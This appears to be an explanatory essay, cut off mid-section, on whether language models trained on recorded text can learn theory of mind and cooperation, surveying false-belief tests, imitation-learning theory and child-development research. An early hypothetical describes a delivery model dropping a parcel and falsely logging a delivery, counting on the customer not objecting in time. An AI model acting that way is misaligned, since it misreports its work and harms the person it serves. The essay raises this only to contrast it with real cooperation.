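# Can models trained on non-interactive data learn to take a partner's perspective and cooperate?

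## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text records people planning together, misleading each other, and sorting out misunderstandings, but the model takes no part in these interactions. Machine learning researchers have not settled whether a learner can use such records to learn to see a situation from a partner's side and work with that partner, or whether it needs practice with partners. Psychologists ask a version of this question about children.

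Suppose a language model steers a delivery robot that is due to hand a parcel to a woman called Mara at the north gate of a market at noon. At half past eleven, the market shuts the north gate and notifies the model, but not Mara, that handovers have moved to the south gate. The model was trained on many stories about missed meetings but has never had to meet anyone.

If someone asks the model where Mara will be at noon, the right answer is the north gate, although the notice names the south gate. Answering correctly requires perspective-taking, which is working out what someone else sees, knows or believes when it differs from one's own knowledge. It is part of theory of mind, the attribution of beliefs, desires and knowledge to others to predict or explain what they do.

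The model might answer correctly but still park the robot at the south gate and wait. Functional use of the inference means acting on it, for example by messaging Mara or driving to the north gate.

Even that falls short of cooperation. Suppose Mara gets the message and replies that she is lost and will be ten minutes late. A model that only aims to close the job could leave the parcel on the ground at noon and log a delivery, having correctly predicted that she won't find out until it is too late to object. Swindlers often use perspective-taking skilfully in the same way. A shared goal is an outcome that each partner pursues as joint while adjusting to and supporting the other's part. If Mara and the robot have one, the robot waits or goes to find her.

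There are three separate questions: whether the learner can represent what its partner knows, whether it acts on that, and whether it holds to the joint outcome. One good result doesn't answer any of them. A robot with the fixed rule "message the customer whenever the address changes" would meet Mara without representing what she knows, and would send the same message even if she were standing in front of the sign. Cooperative competence means reaching good joint outcomes with partners, including partners the learner never met in training, so it is a more demanding standard than a successful meeting.

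### Learning by prediction

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the quantity that training maximises as

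$$L(\mathcal{U}) = \sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k}, \dots, u_{i-1}; \Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, the $k$ tokens before it are the context, and $\Theta$ stands for the parameters. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answer. This stage is pretraining, and the model that comes out of it is a base model. A base model continues text and does nothing else. Given a customer's complaint, it may write a reply, or it may write another complaint.

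Suppose the training text contains a chat in which a man writes that he is waiting at the north gate and a friend tells him that it is shut. Those two people were interacting. She wrote her reply because of his message, and he walked to the other gate because of hers. When the model predicts her reply, it might give most of the probability to her promising to be there in a minute. Training lowers that probability a little, and then the recorded reply, not the model's guess, becomes the context for the next prediction. Van Duijn and colleagues call this by its usual name, teacher forcing. The man never receives the model's guess, so it has no effect on what he does.

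The model's predictions don't change what it reads next. Recorded dialogue is therefore non-interactive data (records that the learner's own actions did not shape), even though the people who wrote it were interacting with each other. The records contain many examples of other people's mistakes and their consequences, but none of the learner's own. How much a learner can gain from other people's mistakes is an open question.

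Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which means further training on example answers, preferences or rewards. Only some of these methods involve interaction.

### Degrees of interaction

In interactive training, the learner acts, a partner or an environment responds, and the result changes the learner. Pretraining on recorded text is not interactive, and neither is supervised fine-tuning, the usual next step, even though its material looks like conversation. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines supervised fine-tuning as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token objective as pretraining. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model for programming and agent work, lists role-playing and multi-turn dialogue among its fine-tuning data. A person or another model wrote the assistant's side of those dialogues, and the learner imitates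 it.

Interaction begins once the learner's own output enters the training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and its scores serve as the reward for the learner's new answers. Where a task has a checkable solution, as in mathematics, a fixed rule can assign the reward instead. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the second model and trains the learner on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. If other models wrote those pairs in advance, the training is not interactive, because the learner's own output plays no part in it. In all these methods, the exchange typically ends after one answer. An answer that assumes too much of the reader may get a low score, but the learner never receives a follow-up question that would show where the reader got confused.

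*MIMESIS* (2026) describes a typical loop for training over many turns. The agent writes a reply, a simulated user answers, and this continues until the conversation ends. The agent has several such conversations for each task. Each conversation gets a reward based on how well the task went, and training makes the replies from the better conversations more likely. The simulator also generates the user's thoughts and reactions, which are left out of the conversation history the agent sees, so the agent has something to infer about its partner. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) varies the partner experimentally, changing only how much of the user's reply reaches the agent.

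One weakness of simulated users is that they are usually language models themselves, so the learner practises with a partner that learned how to interact largely from text. In *MIMESIS* the simulator also stays frozen while the agent trains, whereas a real user gets annoyed, learns the agent's habits, and changes tactics.

At the far end, the learner trains alongside other agents that are also learning. *s³* (2026) trains teams of language-model agents under a common reward, with roughly 51,000 teams per learner on one of its tasks. For comparison, one variant rewards agents for their own success, and another has them imitate successful teams. Partners under a common reward do not have goals of their own in any strong sense. Players in the party game Werewolf come closer to having them, since a few secretly work against the rest. *AgentJet* (2026) reports training on Werewolf both with shared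 parameters, which amounts to self-play (an agent acting with or against copies of itself), and with separate models that learn at the same time.

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, makes a simpler distinction between learning by observation, which includes having things explained, and learning by acting. He notes that few studies compare the two as routes to theory of mind. He also holds that any "one-off" learning strategy is "quite doomed to fail", because people build the ability over years of varied interactions with others. Pretraining is a clear example of a one-off strategy, so this claim directly challenges learning from text. But the argument is based on how humans develop theory of mind, and it does not rule out that a model trained on trillions of words could develop it another way.

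### Testing for a belief, and for its use

The standard test of the first question is the false-belief task. John puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Mary moves the book to a basket. The model then has to complete the sentence "John comes back and looks for the book in the ...". The right continuation is "box", because John last saw the book there, although it is now in the basket.

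Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran this test on 41 openly available models, and their method suits base models because it requires only a continuation. They recorded the probability that each model gave to "box" and to "basket" and took the difference of the logarithms:

$$\text{log odds} = \log P(\text{box}) - \log P(\text{basket})$$

A positive value means the model favours the box. In the matching true-belief version, John stays and watches Mary move the book, so the right answer is "basket" and the value should be negative.

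A model has to pass both versions, because a simple rule is enough to pass either one alone. A model that always names the first hiding place gets every false-belief story right, and one that always names the book's real location gets every true-belief story right. Only answers that change with what John saw are evidence that the model has kept track of what he saw.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that every model it tested did best when the character had the same information as the observer, which is what a bias towards the real location would produce. Wording can create a bias in the other direction. Trott and colleagues found that "John thinks the book is in the..." makes both models and people favour the box more than "John looks for the book in the..." does, whether or not John saw the move. The word "thinks"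 alone suggests a mistake. They also varied which place the story names first and which it names last, producing 192 passages from 12 basic scenarios.

Passing both versions still answers only the first question, because nobody in the experiment has to find the book. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) goes further, using two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it. Mary picks up the can in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model must say whether she is aware of the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. All three answers depend on the same fact about Mary. Strong models, including GPT-5, answered the awareness question correctly more than 95% of the time but did at least 30% worse at predicting what the person would do.

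Those are still answers about a stranger in a story. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had models act. They call the ability to predict another agent's behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to respond well to it functional theory of mind. They measure the second by regret, the reward that the best possible play would have earned minus the reward that the model did earn, over $T$ rounds:

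$$\Delta_{\text{Functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( r_t^{*} - r_t \right)$$

Their simplest test is a hundred rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that plays the same move every time. A win earns 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so random play falls about one point per round short of the best possible score, a gap called regret. The base version of LLaMA-2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.97 per round, about the same as random play. If it had chosen the winning reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05 per round.

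These models are old, so the result is not evidence of what current models can do. It shows that a model can state an inference and still almost completely fail to use it. The result has no bearing on shared goals, because a player in Rock, Paper, Scissors uses what it knows about the other player to beat them.

### Why today's assistants cannot settle it

Success by the best available assistant would not show what models can learn from text alone, because its developers have also trained it through practice.

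*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the full training process for a family of six open models. The largest first learns to predict 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. A "mid-training" stage continues with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion more tokens, now including records of agents at work. The team then applies reinforcement learning in five domains, including search, tool use and following instructions. The model works in a sandbox, with a search engine or in conversation with a simulated user, a verifier scores the outcome, and training favours what succeeded. The team merges the resulting specialists into one model and finishes with another round of training on example answers. Other developers order the stages differently. *GLM-5* puts the examples before the reinforcement learning, and *Olmo 3* (2025) adds a round of preference tuning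 between the two. In each case the finished assistant has had feedback on its own behaviour.

Closed assistants are even worse evidence because, as Trott and colleagues point out, most providers do not disclose how much text they trained a model on, or whether and how they trained it to follow instructions.

Failure is also hard to interpret, because post-training can change how a model uses information it already has. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal states. The probes did well at telling whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. The probes were near perfect in every model at telling whether a negated statement was true, but several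 base models answered badly, which post-training corrected. Neither task concerns what a character believes, so applying the finding to theory of mind is a guess, though a reasonable one.

There is a similar hint in the Rock, Paper, Scissors results. The chat version of LLaMA-2 70B predicted its opponent slightly worse than the base version (92.1% against 96.8%) but played slightly better, with a regret of 0.86 per round. Riemer and colleagues see the same pattern in the smaller LLaMA-2 models and think it is natural, since instruction tuning puts more weight on interactive decisions. However, the error margins on the regret overlap, so the evidence for better play is weak.

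Base models are the better place to look, but they are less free of the influence of interaction than they used to be. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining text in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic, meaning written by models. Such text is still a record for the model being trained, as are the agent logs used in mid-training. But the models that write it have usually been post-trained, so some of what they gained from interaction probably reaches the new base model. The most informative comparison is between versions of one model before and after each training stage, on the same tests. The K2 Team has published 380 checkpoints covering every stage of all six models, so anyone with enough computing power can make this comparison for that family at least.

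## What a learner can get from records of others' behaviour, in theory

What people write depends on what they believe and what they want, so a program can predict their writing better if it infers both from the text so far. This is the basic argument for learning from records. Andreas (2022) tries it out on a toy world in *Language Models as Agent Models* before applying it to real models.

### Guessing at the author

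Andreas imagines an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors a different set, and O-type authors everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is unsigned and has a single author, who writes only what they believe. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them.

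The author's type is a hidden cause of the text. Call it $\theta$. The best possible prediction of the next statement $x_{n+1}$, given the statements so far, is

$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{\theta} P(x_{n+1} \mid \theta, x_1, \dots, x_n)\, P(\theta \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

This sum weights the probability that each type of author would write $x_{n+1}$ next by the probability that an author of that type is writing the article. The network isn't built to compute this sum, but training would push it away from ignoring the author, because a network that did so would still give B-type statements a good share of the probability halfway through a purely A-type article.

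After training, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, which is probably close to the ceiling. Suppose the two sets are equally large, share nothing, and each token is one statement. An O-type author would then draw all five statements from the same set one time in sixteen, and those articles would look exactly like the work of an A-type or B-type author. Errors in about 2% of articles would therefore be unavoidable. When Andreas set the network's starting state to its average state for A-type articles, 89% of what it generated was A-type.

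He claims that real language models do a rough version of this. They sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of an author and of other people in the text, and these representations affect what the model writes. In one experiment he reviews, Belinda Li and colleagues edited a model's internal representation of a full beaker in a laboratory protocol so that it represented an empty one. The model then never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out.

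There is a theoretical reason to expect models to learn some perspective-taking from text alone. In a story where a meeting place changes, people who didn't get the message go to the old place, so a model that tracks who got the message will predict the story better. False-belief tests measure how well real models do this.

The argument gives much less reason to expect shared goals. The encyclopedia network can represent what an A-type author believes, but it has no settled beliefs of its own and may contradict in one article what it generated in the last. In Andreas's example, a model produces "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to sample "sentient". The most likely continuation is then text by someone who believes rutabagas are sentient. Such a model could play a loyal partner or a swindler, depending on which the context suggests. Andreas warns that people can prompt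 models to simulate users with malign intentions.

He notes that models trained to infer a hidden cause without labels often learn the wrong one, and suggests that annotating even a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help. He expects training on text to give models a starting point from which they can learn quickly through interaction, but he doesn't think today's kind of language model can do everything an autonomous agent needs.

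### What text leaves out

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, had argued that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning at all. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things people want to achieve by using the expressions:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Understanding an expression $e$ means recovering the intent $i$ behind it. Intents are usually about something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants open. A language model is trained on a great many examples of $e$ but never on a pair $(e, i)$, and Bender and Koller think no amount of text makes up for this.

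They illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with them, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that in similar cases, and A may well be satisfied. Later, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, so it can't give useful advice.

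Andreas's toy network is a partial answer, because it recovered a hidden cause of the text without labelled pairs. Form alone therefore carries information about the people who produced it. But the network recovered a distinction between kinds of text, and it would have learned the same distinction if every statement about cats had been about coconuts. Bender and Koller can accept this result, because they allow that models learn a useful "reflection" of meaning.

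The disagreement is then about which tasks need the link between language and the world. A delivery robot needs that link to find the south gate, and text alone won't provide it. Working out which gate Mara has in mind mostly requires knowing how what people are told affects what they believe, and how their beliefs affect where they go. Stories describe both repeatedly. The octopus argument is therefore weaker for perspective-taking in conversation than for language as a whole.

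Bender and Koller's argument is also hard to test. In 2019 they gave A's plea about the bear to GPT-2, an early language model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give better answers, but they have been post-trained, so their answers don't show what form alone can teach. Bender and Koller write that if systems trained on text in two languages, with no paired translations, ever translated as well as systems that had the pairs, they would be prepared to conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Because the argument can accommodate such a success, it is little help in predicting what a learner will be able to do.

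Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) point out in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* that most training text is what they call static text, meaning articles, books and encyclopedia entries for a general audience. Writers of such text leave out what they and their readers already know. The text doesn't record why the writer chose these words or which others the writer considered and rejected, yet people draw many of their conclusions about each other from the rejected alternatives. If someone asks where Taylor lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the U.S.", they can conclude that the speaker either doesn't know or doesn't want to tell, because a more specific answer was available. Static text also contains no listener who looks puzzled, so a learner gets no sign of which passages readers failed to follow. And it tends to stay with one protagonist, which leaves the minds of minor characters mostly undescribed.

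In tests from 2022, GPT-3 correctly answered 55% of questions about people's motives and reactions. It correctly answered at most 60% of questions about what characters in stories believed, compared with 90–100% of questions about facts in the same stories. These figures are now only of historical interest.

These gaps are matters of degree. Chat logs and forum threads contain misunderstandings and repairs, and Sap and colleagues suggest dialogue as one possible remedy, but the learner's own messages caused none of those misunderstandings. Sap and colleagues also don't think interactive practice alone is enough, since agents trained in simulated interactions often fail to generalise beyond the simulation. They favour training on text first and then interactively.

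### When a learner's own choice becomes false evidence

A learner can go badly wrong as soon as it acts on its predictions, even if the records leave out nothing that matters for prediction and it predicts them perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a very small example.

There are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize, so $P(\theta = 1) = P(\theta = 2) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. An expert who knows $\theta$ always opens the prize box. The learner has records of many such rounds, which show the expert's choice $a$ and what was in the opened box, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

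As long as the learner only watches, everything is fine. If the expert opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta = 1 \mid a = 1) = \frac{P(a = 1 \mid \theta = 1)\,P(\theta = 1)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a = 1 \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = 1$$

The prize must be in box 1, since the expert wouldn't have opened it otherwise. The learner predicts a prize with certainty and is right every time.

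Now the learner has to choose a box itself by imitating the expert, without being told where the prize is. Its best prediction of the expert's choice is 50% for each box, so it picks at random. Suppose it picks box 1. It then adds this choice to the history and predicts what comes next, just as it did with the expert's choices. The formula above again gives 1, so the learner predicts a prize with certainty. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2, although the true chance of a prize is one half in both cases.

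The mistake is to treat the choice as evidence. The expert's choice depended on $\theta$ and so carried information about it. The learner's choice didn't. Whatever probability $q$ the learner had of picking box 1, that probability was the same wherever the prize was. Ortega and colleagues therefore treat the choice as an intervention, written $do(a)$, which means that the agent sets the action and the action is no sign of any hidden cause. The calculation becomes

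$$P(\theta = 1 \mid do(a = 1)) = \frac{q \times \tfrac{1}{2}}{q \times \tfrac{1}{2} + q \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

and the predicted chance of a prize is

$$P(\text{prize} \mid do(a = 1)) = 1 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

which is correct. Ortega and colleagues call the false certainty a self-delusion. An agent can learn about the world from the effects of its actions, but never from the mere fact that it took them.

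The same arithmetic applies to meeting people, although Ortega and colleagues don't discuss this case. Suppose a market opens either its north or its south gate each day, with equal probability, and a robot learns from the logs of human couriers. Every courier phoned the customer before setting out, but the logs omit the calls. They therefore show every courier driving to the gate where the customer was waiting. The robot has to meet a customer, Mara, but hasn't phoned her, and it picks the south gate at random. If it treats its own driving as evidence of where she is, as it would a courier's, it will be certain that she is at the south gate and see no point in messaging her. If it treats its driving as an intervention, the probability that she is there is one half, and a message is well worth sending.

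The hidden cause here is something the courier knew about the customer. Records of people working together will often have hidden causes of this kind, because people act on what they have learned about each other and rarely write all of it down.

A self-deluded learner may even keep making a choice that keeps failing. Ortega and colleagues give the example of five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best machine but plays it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other single machine, to a third (0.25 against 0.75). But if the imitator also treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, the choice multiplies those odds by six (0.6 against 0.1). The odds therefore double, and each loss makes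 the imitator more confident in machine 3. In one of their three sample runs, the imitator played machine 3 in nineteen of twenty rounds and won five times. In another it got stuck mostly on machine 2, and in the third it found the best machine. When the imitator treated its choices as interventions, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs.

Language models can make the same mistake because their own words enter the context in the same form as everyone else's. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it to tacos and the assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it answers cheeseburgers. The conversation is invented, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

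In Andreas's argument, a text-trained model is good at perspective-taking because it infers authors' beliefs from their words. This works when the author knew the facts, but when the model wrote the words itself, the same inference leads it to treat its own guess as a fact. To avoid this, a model would at least have to tell its own words from other people's. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that pretraining gives it no incentive to do so, because its output never affects the text it learns from. The paper reports that models do recognise and react to their own output after post-training, which typically trains only the assistant's side of a conversation. That removes one obstacle, but a model that recognises its own words may still treat them as evidence. The paper's argument also covers post-training by supervised examples, so the change doesn't obviously require interaction.

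### When the problem goes away

The self-delusion depends on a hidden cause, so copying the expert is safe if the expert acted only on things that the imitator can also see. It is also safe if the imitator can work out the hidden cause from its observations. If a sign on the road showed which gate is open today, the robot would know $\theta$ before it chose, and its choice could add no false evidence. When the observations reveal the cause only partly, the error shrinks as they become more informative, and Ortega and colleagues think that many practical domains will hardly suffer from it.

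The result is therefore a reason to worry about cases where people in the records knew something about their partners that the learner can't see. It gives no reason to expect trouble where the conversation so far contains all the relevant facts, and it doesn't rule out that a text-trained model can act sensibly with a partner.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a well-known example of such errors, in which a driving system sees both the road and the dashboard. In the recordings, the brake light on the dashboard tends to be on when the driver continues braking, so the system learns to brake whenever the light is on. The paper points out that several well-known later studies of this problem implicitly assume that the hidden cause is observable or contained in the observations. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) deals with the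 harder case, in which the expert saw things that the imitator can't. Each of those things is another hidden cause that can link the expert's actions to what the imitator does see. Human couriers are experts of this kind, because they can hear from a customer's voice that she is in a hurry.

A model that predicts well can also have this problem. *Do-JEPA* (2026) studies world models, which learn to predict how a scene will change so that a planner can choose actions. Such a model can learn from logs what happened next, but the planner has to compare what would happen under different actions. In the paper's artificial benchmark, the model with the lowest prediction error had learned nothing about where in the scene an action takes effect. For language models, this means that low error on recorded dialogue is weak evidence about how well the model would do as a participant.

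Ortega and colleagues offer a solution, but it requires an expert who can respond during training. The agent predicts what the expert would do and then acts. The expert, who knows $\theta$, reveals what they would have done at that point, and training raises the probability that the agent assigns to that action. The agent then continues from the situation its own action created. Over many rounds, it learns what an expert would do after its own actions, which reveal nothing about $\theta$.

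Records can't replace the teacher. If the agent drives to the north gate and the recorded courier drove south, the record doesn't show what happens next at the north gate. Continuing from a different record, in which the courier drove north, doesn't help, because Mara may have been somewhere else that day. More data doesn't help either, even if the records contain every possible sequence of events, because the hidden cause shaped all of them. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues concluded that a learner with only records needs extra assumptions about what the hidden causes might be, but left open how to build these in.

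### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Some couriers in the records didn't know beforehand where the customer was. They had forgotten to phone, so they drove to one gate, found nobody there, and called her to ask. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a learner can learn from records alone how to find things out in this way.

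The main experiment uses five variables, A to E. In each episode the computer draws a new set of causal links between them, so that raising A might raise C, which might lower E. The agent first gets five steps to explore. In each step it can set one variable to 4 or −4 and see what happens to the others. Then it receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and its reward depends on the value it achieves.

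The agent learned by behavioural cloning, which here means learning to predict the recorded actions of an expert program, without any practice of its own. The expert tests all five variables in order, starting with a randomly chosen one. It then works out the links from the results and takes the best action for the goal.

The researchers also kept one causal link out of the training data. In the 1,277 training structures, D never influenced E, directly or through other variables, although the two could be correlated when something else affected both. In the test structures, D was the strongest influence on E. To do well, the agent had to discover this link through its own experiments and then use it.

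The agent did so, and its reward was close to the best possible. A simple rule of thumb could also have earned a high reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's final actions with those of four simpler strategies. One repeats whichever intervention gave the highest value of the goal variable. Another repeats the intervention that changed the goal variable most, with the sign flipped if the variable went down. The other two rely on correlations between the variables, with and without controlling for the remaining ones. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than they matched any of these. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marks the five that matter, the agent also learned to test only those five, including in combinations it had never seen in training.

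This success depended on the agent intervening at test time. It performed much worse when it only observed the variables instead of exploring. The agent also needed variety in the training records. With 428 causal structures in training instead of 1,277, it generalised less well to the held-out link, and with 195 it did poorly.

This result is compatible with Ortega and colleagues' claim that an agent can't in general learn to imitate an expert from demonstrations alone, because the expert in the five-variable task has no private information. It tests the variables in an order that doesn't depend on the causal links, so its choice of tests reveals nothing about them, and it bases its final action on results that the agent can also see. Conditioning on such actions is therefore equivalent to treating them as interventions. Lampinen and colleagues present their work as a complement to the earlier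 paper, showing some of the cases in which records are enough.

They also point out that although reading about an experiment is passive, the data in the report still come from an experiment. The internet has many such reports, from scientific papers to accounts of fixing a program, in which people describe what they changed and what happened. A learner can therefore learn the effects of interventions from text without intervening itself.

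The records are especially useful if people explain what they did. In another task, the agent has to pick the object that is unique in colour, shape or texture, and only one of these properties counts in a given episode. Lampinen and colleagues made one set of training data ambiguous by making each rewarded object unique in all three. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when a different object was unique in each property, and the same held for explanations about colour or texture. Such explanations give the reason for a choice, which is part of what Sap and colleagues find missing from static text. The experiment doesn't show how often people in ordinary records explain how they understood each other.

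Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the odd-one-out task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that had only been pretrained. The prompt contained four worked games, in which the rewarded feature was always one of two, say colour or shape. The model then had to choose its own experiments in a game that rewarded texture. It succeeded when the worked games included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and failed to generalise without them.

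The success is somewhat fragile. For each condition, the researchers picked the best of ten sampled prompts by testing them on games with the two familiar features. When the expert in the worked games stopped experimenting as soon as it had found the rewarded feature, as a sensible person would, performance with texture held out fell drastically. Still, a model with no interactive training experimented and used the results.

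None of these tasks contains a partner. The variables have no knowledge or goals, and the agent can try all five without social consequences. Asking a customer which gate she is at is a similar kind of experiment, and people ask such questions in plenty of text. But a partner may give a vague answer, tire of questions, or draw conclusions about the asker. Lampinen and colleagues describe their causal structures as small and simple, and they expect that training with interaction would generally produce more robust strategies.

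### A passive learner with the same data

The most direct test of whether practice matters is to give two learners the same data but let only one of them produce it. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) did this with agents that play Atari video games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 study in which Richard Held and Alan Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

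The agents in the 2021 study learn a value for each action in each situation, an estimate of the total reward that will follow, and mostly take the action with the highest value. The active agent learns from games it plays itself. The passive agent has the same architecture and trains on the same batches of experience in the same order, but it plays only when the researchers evaluate it. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately, even though the same data was enough for the active agent.

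The difference between the two agents comes from actions that the active agent rarely takes. Both agents learn similar values for common actions because the data contain many examples of them. For rare actions, each network has to extrapolate, and it sometimes greatly overestimates the value. When the active agent overestimates an action, it tries it, gets a disappointing result and corrects the value. The passive agent overestimates other actions, which the active agent has no reason to try, so the data never include the results that would correct those errors. After long training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average.

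Ostrovski and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Too little training wasn't the cause, since additional training on the same data made the passive agent worse. Starting out as a poor player didn't explain the failure either. In one variant, they copied a good agent, stopped training the original, and trained the copy on the games the original went on playing. The copy's performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

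The gap between the passive and active agents became much smaller when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared when half did. The gap also shrank greatly, and in some games closed, when the passive agent learned to reproduce the active agent's values for all actions, including those the active agent had not taken. Information about rejected alternatives can thus partly replace experience, but Sap and colleagues say that text seldom contains this kind of information.

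These results don't apply directly to language models, because next-word prediction is closer to behavioural cloning than to learning values. A clone has to reproduce what the expert did and doesn't need to estimate how good other actions would have been, so the error that made the passive Atari players fail doesn't arise in the same form. This is probably part of why the cloned agents of Lampinen and colleagues did so well. Ostrovski and colleagues also note that other researchers have had good results from fixed data with far larger and more varied collections of games, and pretraining text is also large and varied.

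One part of their explanation does apply here. Any learner makes small errors when it acts, and these lead to situations that the records cover less well, where it makes further errors. Because of teacher forcing, a language model never has to continue from its own errors in pretraining. An awkward message to Mara could produce an irritated reply that is rare in the logs, because the human couriers seldom wrote such messages. Practice would show the learner how she responds to its own awkward messages, and if the Atari figures apply here, even a modest amount might help.

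### Learning interactively and acting interactively

A learner can interact with its environment during training and also afterwards, when its parameters are fixed but it can still see what one action did before choosing the next. The cloned agent in the five-variable task interacted only after training. It did badly when Lampinen and colleagues allowed it only to observe, but this result doesn't show whether practice during training was necessary. The Atari study varied only interaction during training. Both agents could respond to the game during evaluation, and the passively trained one still failed.

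A base model without any interactive training can still act interactively in every conversation. If it messages Mara, her answer becomes part of its context and can change what it does next. It can learn something from her answer that no record could contain, such as which gate she is standing at today. But it has to learn the tendency to ask from training, which will happen only if the records include enough people who didn't know something and asked. A model trained on records of well-informed couriers would learn to drive straight to a gate and wait.

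The distinction matters for reading tests, in which a model reads a finished story and fills in a blank without interacting in either sense. A model that fails such a test might have passed if it could ask questions, and a pass doesn't show whether the model would have thought to ask. Testing the same model before and after interactive training, on a task where it can question its partner, would separate the effect of practice from the benefit of getting an answer.

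## What children learn from conversation and from overhearing

Held and Hein could give two animals the same experience and let only one of them control it. Researchers can't do this with children, because a child who overhears her parents talking also talks with them herself. Psychologists instead study children whose circumstances cut them off from some of the talk around them, and use short training programmes that add a little of one kind of talk.

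Researchers expect different results depending on where they think an understanding of other people comes from. Some think it grows out of doing things together, while others think language supplies an essential part of it.

### Doing things together

In 2005, Michael Tomasello and colleagues argued that human cooperation rests on shared intentionality. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* reports that they defined this as partners collaborating towards a goal they are both committed to and coordinating their roles in pursuing it. Two people who happen to be heading for the same destination have the same goal but not a joint one. *Meaning as mentalization* contrasts them with two people walking together, where one waits if the other stops to tie a shoe.

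Shared goals are accompanied by joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and know that they both do. According to Tomasello, infants are capable of this before they can talk, and they need it to start learning language. Pointing has no fixed meaning, so people interpret it by what they are doing together. If a father and daughter are building a tower and she points at a block, he understands that she wants it next. If they are tidying up, he understands the same gesture to mean that he has missed one.

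The theory concerns motives as much as skills. In *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022) describe uniquely human "skills and motivations" for coordinating with one another. According to *What's Yours Is Mine*, children of two or three already cooperate with strangers, whereas other species, such as gorillas, typically cooperate only with familiar individuals.

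The theory of shared intentionality doesn't imply that practice with partners is what makes a learner cooperative. *Exploring shared intentionality* (Persson, Sauciuc and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version of the theory, in which shared intentionality is a recent human adaptation that no other ape has. Chimpanzees also spend their lives among partners. If the theory is right, joint activity develops the ability in a learner that is already disposed to share goals, but might do little for one that isn't. Persson and colleagues add that researchers still dispute the nature and scope of the concept.

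### Learning about beliefs from sentences

The rival view is based on complement clauses, which follow verbs of speaking and thinking, like "that she baked the bread" in "Miriam said that she baked the bread." That sentence can be true even if the bread came from a shop, whereas "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" can't. In *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, de Villiers and de Villiers (2025) argue that these clauses give a child a way to represent a false statement and assign it to somebody's mind, which pictures and single words don't.

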